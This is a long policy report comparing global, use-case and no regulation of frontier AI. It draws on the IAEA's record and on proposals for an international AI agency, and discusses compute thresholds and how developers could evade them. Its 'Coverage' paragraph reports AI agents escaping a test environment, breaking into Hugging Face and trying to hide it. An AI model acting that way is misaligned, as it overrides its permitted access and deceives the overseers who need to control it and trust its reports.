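# Three ways to govern frontier AI: a single global regulator, regulation by use case, or no regulation

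## The three options and whom each would bind

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones available at the time. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, such as writing software, answering medical questions and drafting contracts, and companies can build it into many products. Software made for a single use, such as reading X-rays, is not frontier AI. As models improve, this year's frontier model may not count as one next year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser definition, which includes any general-purpose model or system no more than a year behind the best.

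Governments have not settled whether or how to govern these models. People usually debate three choices: one regulator for the whole world, rules for particular uses of AI, or no new rules. Each choice constrains different people, so it helps to know first who is involved at each step from making computer chips to using a chatbot.

### From chip to user

Chip companies such as Nvidia supply specialised processors to cloud providers such as Microsoft and Amazon, which run them in data centres and rent out the computing power. A developer, the company or group that trains a frontier model, uses that power to adjust the model's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, until the model performs well. Few can afford this, and Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Regulating Under Uncertainty* (2024), a survey of AI law around the world, attributes the industry's concentration to the vast data,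 scarce chips and costly computation that training requires.

The developer can keep the parameters private and sell access over the internet, or publish them, which makes the model open-weight, so anyone can download, run and alter it. A product builder then turns the model into a product for a particular purpose, such as ranking job applications. A deployer is the organisation that uses the model or product, such as an employer, bank or hospital. The last group includes users and people who are affected by the system's output without using it, such as an applicant whose CV it ranked. One company can have several of these roles, as OpenAI does by training models and building ChatGPT on them.

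Who is held responsible for a harm can depend on where the model ends and the product begins. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents, and found no clear and consistent definition of either term. They propose that a model consists of the trained parameters and their architecture, and that a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Two of their cases show why the distinction matters. In China, a court convicted the makers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. The court found that parts of the app had elicited the material, and did not blame the underlying model. In Italy, the data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over OpenAI's use of personal data in training. The service returned after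 OpenAI added disclosures to the product, but the data may have remained embedded in the model.

### Three options, three different questions

The options need exact definitions, because people use the same words for quite different proposals.

- A **global regulator** is one international body with authority over frontier AI in all participating states. It works through binding standards, inspection or licences, a licence being permission to train or release a model.
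- **Use-case regulation** consists of rules triggered by what people use an AI system for, whatever model lies underneath.
- **No regulation** means no AI-specific binding rules. General law, lawsuits, markets and voluntary commitments still apply.

The three options concern different decisions that anyone drafting a law has to make: who will enforce it, what brings a person or company under it, and whether it applies before harm occurs or afterward.

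Choosing a global regulator settles only who enforces the rules. That regulator could license every model above a compute threshold (a set amount of computation used in training), or it could ignore training and ban one use, such as designing pathogens, everywhere. Regulating by use case settles only what triggers a rule. A city, a national government or a treaty body could enforce the rule, which could require tests before a product goes on sale or impose fines afterwards. Choosing no regulation mostly affects when the law acts, since courts usually act once somebody has been hurt, although older approval regimes for medicines or aircraft would still apply in advance.

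A government can therefore combine the options. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says that five approaches may be needed together: targeted rules for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. The duty on developers fits none of the three options. It is developer-based regulation, which applies according to who trains a model or how capable the model is. California has already passed rules of this kind.

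The third option, no regulation, would still leave existing law in force. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*, a 2023 commentary, quotes Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission: "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." Her agency and three others had announced that they would apply existing statutes to AI, and the federal employment regulator had warned that AI tools for hiring and pay could break discrimination law. An employer that rejects applicants because of their race acts illegally whether or not it uses software. The third option would remove any duties to test, report or ask permission that apply only because AI is involved.

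Stanford Cyber Policy Center arranges countries along a continuum by how much pressure the state puts on companies. At one end is laissez-faire, which it mostly identifies with the United States, and at the other is command and control, where the state dictates and companies comply, with China as the example. The European Union sits between them with co-regulation, in which officials and companies work out responses together as harms come to light. A companion summary, Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report Unpacks Governance Strategies and Risk Analysis for Generative AI*, describes the American model more precisely as "encouraged self-regulation", because the Biden administration had pressed companies for voluntary commitments. The placement of the United States dates from 2024, before the executive order of June 2026 on vetting new models. The continuum measures only state pressure,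 so a global regulator could sit at almost any point on it.

### The case for each

The argument for a global regulator starts from harms that cross borders. Someone in one country can use a model trained in a second to attack hospital computers in a third, and the victims' government may have no authority over the developer. Britain is in that position because companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes. Companies may also leave a country to avoid its rules, which they could not do if the same rules applied everywhere. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) urges Britain to use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies to secure global guardrails against losing control of increasingly powerful AI. It attaches the condition that the United States and China take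 part, and the whole case depends on that condition. Guardrails are also weaker than a regulator, since states can agree on principles and keep enforcement to themselves.

The argument for use-case rules is that harm depends on context. A model that invents a fact while helping with a fantasy novel has done its job, but if it invents a drug dose, it may kill a patient. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) cites Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, for the view that governments should regulate the uses of AI and leave the underlying technology alone. Brookings similarly argues that a single rule covering both AI in a video game and AI that could threaten critical infrastructure would be too strict for the first and too lax for the second. Use-case rules also draw on existing knowledge, since a medicines regulator already understands the harm a wrong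 diagnosis can do. These arguments assume that the harm belongs to some identifiable use. The Bishop of Hereford disputed that assumption in a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026 (Hansard, 2026), telling peers that the risks experts warn about are not specific to any sector and asking for guardrails at the point of development.

Eric Schmidt, the former executive chairman of Google, argues for no regulation. "There's no one in government who can get it right," he said of AI oversight, in remarks that Brookings quotes, and he would rather have the companies "define reasonable boundaries". The Stanford Cyber Policy Center does not share his conclusion, but it accepts that most of the expertise is in the private sector and that governments often lack the knowledge to design and enforce a new regime. Rules written without that knowledge can lock in the wrong safeguards for years. They can also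 favour large companies over start-ups, as Lord Young of Acton argued in the Lords debate, because only large companies can afford compliance departments. He added that Anthropic had submitted its Mythos model to Britain's AI Security Institute for a safety evaluation, which he took as proof that companies have commercial reasons to be careful.

Schmidt's conclusion, though, depends not only on officials knowing too little but also on companies knowing enough and acting on what they know. Rishi Sunak, as British prime minister in 2023, declined to "rush to regulate" but doubted that companies knew enough. Ritchie and colleagues report his view that developers did not fully understand their own models and should not be "marking their own homework". Lord Watson of Invergowrie doubted that companies would all act on what they knew. He told the Lords that Anthropic had held Mythos back from the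 public, but that a company more driven by profit might not. Anthropic's caution is weak evidence of how the rest of the industry would behave.

### Britain's sector regulators

Britain is the plainest example of use-case regulation. It has no general AI statute, and each existing regulator deals with AI in its own field under the laws it already enforces. Ritchie and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI trace how this became policy. In a July 2022 paper, the government wrote that "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself" and asked regulators to prefer guidance and voluntary measures to new burdens. It kept this approach in its March 2023 white paper, after ChatGPT had appeared, and judged it premature to make specific rules for the models behind such chatbots.

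In January 2026 ministers asked 19 regulators each to produce a plan to support safe AI innovation and an annual progress report. DSIT and DBT's *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation* (2026) lists the regulators, which include the Civil Aviation Authority, the medicines regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, the schools inspectorate and Natural England. Different bodies therefore oversee software that schedules aircraft maintenance and software that reads medical scans. Both might run on the same frontier model, but none of the 19 is responsible for regulating the model itself.

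The British approach is close to the no-regulation option, since few of its binding rules mention AI. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute said that the real contrast was between existing regulators and "setting up something new". He pointed out that Britain already has bodies that work across sectors, such as the competition and data protection authorities. The approach still counts as use-case regulation, because the government has directed its regulators to deal with AI and some of them, such as the medicines regulator, can demand evidence before a product reaches anyone.

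Ritchie and colleagues argued in 2025 that Britain should keep this system and add a regulator for the most advanced AI development. They say developers are better placed than hospitals or banks to find out what a model can do, and that developers can change the training data or teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, which their customers cannot do. They add that a fault in one widely used model could spread to thousands of products, which is roughly why governments supervise the largest banks directly. They answer Ng's objection by pointing out that other industries are regulated at several stages. A drug company has to prove its medicine safe enough to sell, and a doctor still has to prescribe it properly. They propose duties of safety, transparency, and security against theft of models, written as principles so that companies can choose how to meet them. They concede that Britain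 is a small market and that companies may leave rather than comply.

The analogy with medicines supports the case for a single global regulator less than it seems to. A regulator can test a drug against the disease it treats, but a general-purpose model has no comparable list of purposes. Sector regulators face the same difficulty, though, and have less access to the model.

The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" on the few companies building the most powerful models, but *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, found in October 2026 that the government had introduced no such legislation. The AI Security Institute tests frontier models before and after release, but it depends on companies' cooperation. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026) calls the law "patchy and confused", with no single body to coordinate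 it, and recommends an AI bill and a new regulator. In its reply of 20 November, the government stressed the role of the existing specialist regulators. Ten days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that common international principles should come before further national legislation, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026). Britain, the country that relies most plainly on use-case rules, is now looking to an international agreement to cover what those rules omit, and Burnham hopes the G20 will reach one in November 2027.

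### Innovation, enforcement and coverage

Three yardsticks make the options comparable.

**Innovation** covers both the building of models and their adoption by everyone else, and a rule can slow one without affecting the other. Ritchie and colleagues expect most of the economic gain to come from practical applications. If they are right, a burdensome rule for hospitals and employers could reduce growth more than an equally burdensome rule for a handful of developers. Rules can also affect competition, and Brookings warns that licences tend to entrench the companies that hold them. But rules can help adoption if they build trust, since the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that AI will not spread through the economy if people do not trust it.

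**Enforcement** requires authority over the company, knowledge of what it is doing, and the power to stop it. The same committee found that Britain has no statutory right of access to frontier models and no power to halt their deployment. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the government proposed a clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. Britain could use this power on a company with no British office only if the company wanted to keep its British customers or its home government helped.

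**Coverage** is the set of harms that a rule can apply to. Rough recounts that in the summer of 2026, AI agents running on an OpenAI model escaped a test environment during an internal evaluation, broke into the machine-learning company Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done. A rule about hiring or medicine would not have applied, because no employer, bank or hospital had deployed the agents, although the ordinary law on computer intrusion still did.

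The table shows whom each option would bind in principle. A global regulator would first bind states through a treaty, then companies through the laws those states pass.

| Actor | Global regulator | Use-case regulation | No regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers and cloud providers | Possibly, if the body tracks computing power | No | General trade and competition law |
| Developers | Yes, the main target | Only where they supply a regulated use | Liability law and their own commitments |
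| Product builders | Only if they substantially retrain a frontier model | Yes | Consumer and product law |
| Deployers | Rarely | Yes, the main target | Discrimination, privacy and sector law |
| Users | No | Rarely | Criminal and civil law |

Contracts can shift these burdens. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that British law leaves developers far too free to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are less able to spot or prevent risks.

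## The International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for AI

A global regulator for AI would need a treaty, inspectors and a way to punish violators. Its supporters most often name the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate in Vienna, as a model. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that the world "urgently" needs something like the IAEA for AI. The agency dates from 1957, so there is a long record to check the idea against.

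### From declaration to penalty

The agency promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. The checks, known as safeguards, rest on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and accept inspection. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) accept inspection only where they volunteer for it.

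*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the agency reaches a judgement about a state. With the political stages added, the process has four steps.

1. The state declares its nuclear material. Each facility submits an itemised list of what it holds, giving the type, quantity, form and location of the material and any changes since the last list.
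2. Inspectors visit, count the items, take samples and compare the results with the declaration. If a plant held 500 kilograms at the last count, then received 200 and shipped 150, it should hold 550. A count of 530 means that somebody has to explain the missing 20.
3. Analysts combine the inspection results with trade data, news reports and other open sources, and draw a conclusion about each state roughly once a year. The agency's board of governors, made up of 35 states, votes on whether a state has broken its obligations.
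4. After a finding of non-compliance, the board has to report the state to the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto them, and the five are the same nuclear powers.

Wasil (2024) explains in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* that the agency does technical research, carries out inspections, and weighs evidence, but leaves the consequences to the Security Council and individual governments. It cannot punish anyone, and it cannot license reactors, which is a job for national regulators. A global AI regulator that licensed models would have a power that the IAEA, the usual template for such a body, has never had.

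### Iraq, North Korea, Syria and Iran

Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) calls the IAEA's safeguards "extraordinarily successful", with the exception of Iraq in the late 1980s. Iraq had joined the NPT and let inspectors see the material it declared, but elsewhere it was secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. Inspectors mostly checked declarations and had no routine right to look anywhere else, so they found no discrepancies. The scale of the programme became known only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

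The main reform was the Additional Protocol, which the board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it must report on a much wider range of nuclear activity, including research and the manufacture of equipment, and admit inspectors at short notice to places where it has declared no nuclear material. Inspectors can wipe surfaces there and test the dust for traces of enriched uranium. But states can refuse the protocol or stop applying it. Iran applied it voluntarily from December 2003 to February 2006, took it up again in January 2016 and stopped in February 2021, according to the IAEA (2025).

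The agency's inspectors noticed a problem in North Korea early, but the country's nuclear programme has kept growing. Their samples in 1992 pointed to more plutonium than the government had declared. North Korea later left the treaty, and in 2009 it expelled the inspectors, who have not been back. The agency now monitors the country through satellite images and open sources such as state media photographs. The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026) reports that the agency concluded from these that a new building at the Yongbyon nuclear complex could house up to 28 cascades, or linked groups of enrichment centrifuges. In November 2026 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said North Korea had also extended its original enrichment plant there, according to AsiaOne's *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at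 Yongbyon* (2026).

Syria hid a reactor that North Korea had built for it in the eastern province of Deir el-Zor. The agency's board found Syria in breach in 2011, and the case then stayed open for fifteen years. Inspectors gained access because of a change of government rather than pressure from the agency. After the fall of President Bashar al-Assad, the new authorities led them to two sites in August 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe*. Stephanie Liechtenstein (2026) of the Associated Press reports in *UN nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria's past* that the board voted unanimously to close the investigation the next month.

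Iran's case has lasted more than twenty years. After Iranian whistleblowers exposed a secret nuclear programme, the agency investigated, and in 2006 its board reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. The sanctions led to a 2015 deal in which Iran accepted limits on its programme and extensive inspection in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. In June 2022 Iran removed the surveillance equipment the agency had installed under the deal, and the IAEA (2025) reported that it could never restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges Iran had made.

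In June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that month, and Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed plants ever since. Its last verified stock included 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons grade. The agency's rule of thumb is that 25 kilograms of the fissile isotope uranium-235 may be enough for a bomb, so the stock could make about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Iran has not said what happened to the stock.

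The board then waited more than a year before taking the mandatory step of reporting Iran to the UN Security Council. The UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, says the delay was meant to give Iran time to cooperate. On 9 September 2026 the board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran, with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and since both have vetoes on the Council, the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) judges that the Council is unlikely to act. In the quarter before the board's November meeting, the only inspections in Iran were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

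Governments could refuse an AI agency's inspections with the same excuse Iran gives the IAEA. The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* reports Iran's complaint that the United States, as a board member, would learn what inspectors found and could use it to plan more attacks. An inventory of the world's largest data centres would similarly help an air force choose targets or a spy agency steal a model. Krawec suggests that an AI agency keep such inventories confidential, as the IAEA does with state declarations, but that would not reassure a government that distrusts the agency's members.

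Wasil compares Iran with two cases from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which is similar in design to the IAEA and can launch some inspections at twelve hours' notice. The OPCW suspended Syria's privileges in 2021 for breaking the chemical weapons ban, but Russia's support for Syria blocked stronger measures in the Security Council. In 2024 the United States determined that Russian troops had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, but the OPCW did not open an official investigation. Wasil concludes that, for AI, inspectors can give governments facts they would otherwise lack, but penalties depend on what the major powers want at the time.

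Wasil still thinks an AI agreement could be worthwhile, because it would only have to last until researchers, perhaps in one joint laboratory, learned to control very capable systems. That might take 10, 30 or 50 years, but the United States withdrew from the Iran deal in 2018, two years after it took effect.

### When inspection deters

A government that is thinking of cheating has to weigh what it would gain against what it might lose. Let *p* be the probability that inspectors catch it, *L* the penalty if they do, and *G* the gain from cheating. Inspection deters when

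*p* × *L* > *G*.

Suppose a secret programme is worth $10 billion to a government and sanctions would cost it $40 billion. If inspectors have a 50 percent chance of finding the programme, the expected penalty is $20 billion, so cheating does not pay. Cheating pays only if the chance of detection is below 25 percent, which is the programme's value (*G*) divided by the cost of sanctions (*L*). At 20 percent, for example, the expected penalty is $8 billion.

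If the government has an ally that can veto sanctions, it might put the chance of sanctions at only 5 percent even if inspectors catch it. The penalty it expects if caught would then drop from $40 billion to $2 billion. With even odds of detection, the expected cost of cheating would be $1 billion. Better inspections would not deter the government, because even certain detection would raise that cost to only $2 billion, well below the $10 billion it would gain by cheating.

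In Iraq before 1991, the probability of detection, *p*, was close to zero at the sites used for its secret weapons program. In North Korea it is close to one, but the government has been willing to bear the penalty, *L*. The Additional Protocol raised *p* but did not change *L*.

The formula is crude. Leaders act on their own guess about *p*, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024) argues that the presence of inspectors shapes what they think they can get away with. Early detection can also reduce *G*, because other governments may stop the programme before it produces anything. A veto at the UN does not remove every penalty, since states can still impose their own sanctions or drop bombs, as happened to Iran.

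The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal also found a way round the veto. The old UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could only help restore them. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in September 2025. Russia calls it illegal, and a year later Russia and China vetoed an extension for the panel of experts meant to monitor the restored sanctions, as Gulf News' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reports. The sanctions remain in force, but evading them is now easier to hide. A Russian veto had already ended the monitoring of sanctions on North Korea in 2024.

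The numbers look worse for AI because the United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, both have vetoes in the Security Council. An agency that copied the NPT's exemption for the great powers would leave out the two states it most needed to inspect. *G* could also be enormous if a government believed that the first country to build far more capable AI would gain a lasting military advantage. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes ending exports of advanced chips to states that do not regulate frontier AI to an agreed standard, a penalty that needs no Security Council vote. This might persuade a country that imports its chips, but it would put much less pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of them.

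### What an AI inspector would count

Uranium is suited to inspection because it is physical, scarce and essential to a uranium bomb. A trained model is a file that anyone who has it can copy, so proposals for AI inspection mostly concern the chips used for training. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage describes an agency that would know where the biggest data centres are and could inspect them, but he argues that it would not be enough to prevent international crises over AI.

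Belfield makes the fullest case for counting computation. Frontier training needs expensive and conspicuous buildings full of advanced chips, and very few companies can supply the parts. Each dual-use nuclear good under export control has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips have one to three. Belfield also expected in 2024 that a threshold would rarely apply, because each frontier developer would start a frontier training run only once or twice a year.

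The threshold Belfield discusses is 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications a chip performs. A standard 2024 chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training, after allowing for time spent waiting for data. At that rate, one chip would need 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 8,000 years, to reach the threshold. Reaching it in 90 days (7.8 million seconds) would take about 32,000 chips, which a developer would find hard to hide.

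It could, however, use fewer chips for longer. About 8,000 would finish the same run in a year. An inspector therefore has to know how many chips there are, how long they have been running and what they were doing. The comparison with uranium fails here, because the same chip can train a forbidden model one day and forecast the weather the next. Belfield describes one proposal in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the work.

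Krawec looks for an AI equivalent to each of 24 IAEA tools. The equivalent of the nuclear inventory is a confidential list of the chips, servers, memory and networking equipment in a data centre. Krawec rates its feasibility as low, because no central body exists that could demand such a list. Krawec rates a public database of news reports, company announcements and chip shipments as much more feasible, since researchers could build it without anyone's permission. The database would help an agency decide where to look, but it would have missed Iraq's secret buildings for the same reason the inspectors did.

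### Ways round the count

Belfield assumes that more capable models will keep needing more computation, and concedes that the case would weaken if training became much more efficient or if developers learned to spread it over many sites. The agency's figure of 25 kilograms stays useful because the physics of a bomb does not change. Better AI training methods can produce the same ability with fewer operations, so each year more models with that ability fall below a fixed threshold. Regulators could lower the threshold, but it would then cover more ordinary companies too.

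Inference, the computation a model does when people use it, causes a different problem. A model can answer a hard question better if it tries many times or reasons at greater length. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but might need only 10²⁴ if it does more work on each answer. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, but the effect on an inspector's job is drastic.

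| Training run | Operations (FLOP) | Chips needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, on Belfield's figure | 2 × 10²⁵ | 6,400 |
| A run at the threshold | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| The same ability, if training became four times as efficient | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 8,000 |
| The same ability, with more work at inference, on Ansari's example | 10²⁴ | 320 |
| The largest run Belfield thought possible by 2030 | 2 × 10²⁹ | 64 million |

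Distillation is another way to stay under the threshold. A developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, and the small model gains much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the computation. An inspector who looked only at the small model's training run would see nothing unusual. Ansari lists related methods, such as fine-tuning an existing model or reusing parts of one, and notes that developers can compress some models until they run on consumer hardware. Once a company has published a model's weights, an inspector cannot account for every copy.

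A developer can evade a count of the chips at each site by spreading them across many sites. If it splits 32,000 chips among 100 sites, each site has 320 and looks like an ordinary small data centre. The chips have to exchange results constantly during training, so slow connections between sites delay it, but better methods of distributed training reduce the delay.

An agency could respond by monitoring inference as well. Using the same scale as an earlier companion study of twenty hardware controls, Ansari rates twenty ways to monitor what a model is doing, verify claims about it and enforce limits. Fifteen of these methods already have some technical basis in commercial use. Cloud companies could, for instance, check who their customers are, as banks do. But a customer who trains a frontier model is easy to identify and rents thousands of chips for months, whereas requests to use a model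 arrive in huge numbers and often come from other software. Inspecting those requests would also intrude on users' privacy far more than inspecting a training run does.

These ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the twenty, agreed on five and was slightly more pessimistic about the other two. The ratings assume that whoever runs the model cooperates. Ansari finds none of the twenty adequate against a technically capable state that is running the model itself, and an international agency would have to inspect states.

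## Proposals for a global AI agency and what the United Nations has set up

AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), though people have been proposing one since 2023. OpenAI has proposed it most often, and its proposals have become milder.

### From an inspectorate to a forum

In May 2023 three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published *Governance of superintelligence*, about AI far more capable than human experts. It called for an international authority over any project above a set level of capability or computing power. The authority would inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely a company could deploy a model. Companies would adopt parts of this voluntarily, and individual countries would then legislate. The founders wanted each country, rather than the authority,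 to decide questions such as what an AI may say.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, backed a body like the IAEA the same year, according to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). That draft treaty went further than OpenAI, proposing a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

Altman made the comparison again in New Delhi in February 2026, but the body he described there would coordinate regulation, according to The Standard's *OpenAIs Altman says world urgently needs AI regulation*. In May, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, suggested that the United States lead a body with China as a member. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that Lehane would start by linking the US government's AI testing centre to the safety institutes other countries are creating. White House officials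 had already indicated that they would reject worldwide governance of AI.

A month later Lehane's description had changed. After a lunch between AI executives and G7 leaders, he told reporters that those present were moving towards agreement on a forum for "the different democratic countries", which would seem to leave out China. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reports that he hoped common standards would help countries keep their access to frontier models. Altman set out the plan in the Financial Times in July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that his forum would agree standards, analyse risks and supply the technology to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". Its main sanction would be to withhold the products of OpenAI and its rivals,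 whereas the 2023 authority could have restricted a release.

Guterres made the most recent call on 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados. He asked governments to begin discussing an "AI Risk Management Framework" with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wants the framework within a year. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor would have to complete the work.

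The host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, wanted more immediate protections. She agreed that a developer should pay if its AI agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should be able to cut off a model in an emergency. "It has to be a condition of the sale," she said, in a UN News report carried by allAfrica (2026). A small country can write these terms into a contract without waiting for a treaty, as long as the developer is still willing to sell to it.

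### Four designs

The proposals differ most in what happens to a government that refuses to take part. Under the mildest design, a standards body, that government faces few consequences. Experts agree on tests and publish their findings, and national regulators decide whether to use them. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, compared Altman's forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired. The G20 countries created that board after the 2008 crisis, and its standards have no legal force until countries adopt them.

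*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies.

1. Member states agree on minimum standards for AI that could threaten public safety.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law, and its own regulator supervises the companies.
3. The organisation checks whether the law and the regulator actually work, and certifies the state if they do.
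4. Certified states refuse to import goods that have AI from an uncertified state anywhere in their supply chain. They can also refuse to sell that state advanced chips.

Aviation already works roughly like this. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether other countries meet the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization. If a country does not, the agency can keep that country's airlines out of the United States.

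Trager and colleagues propose a way to make governments impose the trade bans. Such bans hurt the country that imposes them, so each government would rather leave them to others. Under the plan, the organisation could make imposing the bans a condition of certification, and a state that failed to do so would lose access to other members' markets. They admit that software is harder to control at a border than physical goods. A customs officer can turn back a shipment of chips, but can't easily tell whether the engineers who designed a car used an uncertified model. The plan does not cover military AI.

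Belfield's package starts with national rules and adds an agency and a treaty, and it could take decades to put in place. Developers would notify their government before a frontier training run and might later need its approval. They would report on their security, and regulators could hold back a release until independent tests satisfied them. An International AI Agency would then harmonise and monitor these national regimes. It would begin with joint testing by the existing government safety institutes and reach trial inspections of data centres only in the last of five phases. The treaty would penalise states outside the system by banning chip exports to them. Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies eventually train frontier models together in heavily secured facilities.

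The most drastic design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with present methods would wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold that Belfield discusses. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored building. A council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would run the agreement. The agreement would last until researchers could make superintelligence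 safe, possibly for decades.

Scher and colleagues would also ban research into better training methods, because of an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. After *n* years, an ability that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP would take

10²⁴ ÷ 3ⁿ.

If the compute needed to train the model fell threefold each year, it would drop below 10²² FLOP during the fifth year. Anyone could then legally train the model without telling an inspector. Governments would enforce the research ban by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

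The chip limit also leaves a gap, because a private group could do some of the training that requires approval on hardware that nobody monitors. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but only 18 days to reach 10²².

| Design | Powers | Members | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards forum (Altman's version) | Sets standards, analyses risks | States and companies that accept the rules, led by the US | Loss of access to frontier models |
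| Certification (Trager and colleagues) | Audits national regulators | Any state that meets the standards, perhaps a few at first | Import bans, possibly chip export bans |
| National rules, agency and treaty (Belfield) | Harmonises national rules, later inspects data centres | States with certified frontier rules | No advanced chips |
| Halt (Scher and colleagues) | Bans large training runs and some research, tracks chips | US and China first, then nearly all states | Sanctions, then disruption of the project |

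### What already exists

The UN General Assembly set up two AI bodies in August 2025. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel, has 40 members from all five UN regions, and its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel has warned that AI could do catastrophic damage with or without deliberate misuse, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) explains that the co-chairs left policy recommendations out of the panel's first report because they thought that giving advice would politicise the evidence.

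The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for discussion between governments. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, reports that delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants attended its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Guterres noted that 111 of the countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI before. Including them is an achievement, but many came for something other than safety rules. In written consultations before the session, governments ranked building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The Dialogue's present mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

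China is building its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation. The United States has gathered 24 signatories for Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Neither project is a safety regulator, though Tanner and colleagues describe China's plan as an alternative institutional structure for AI governance.

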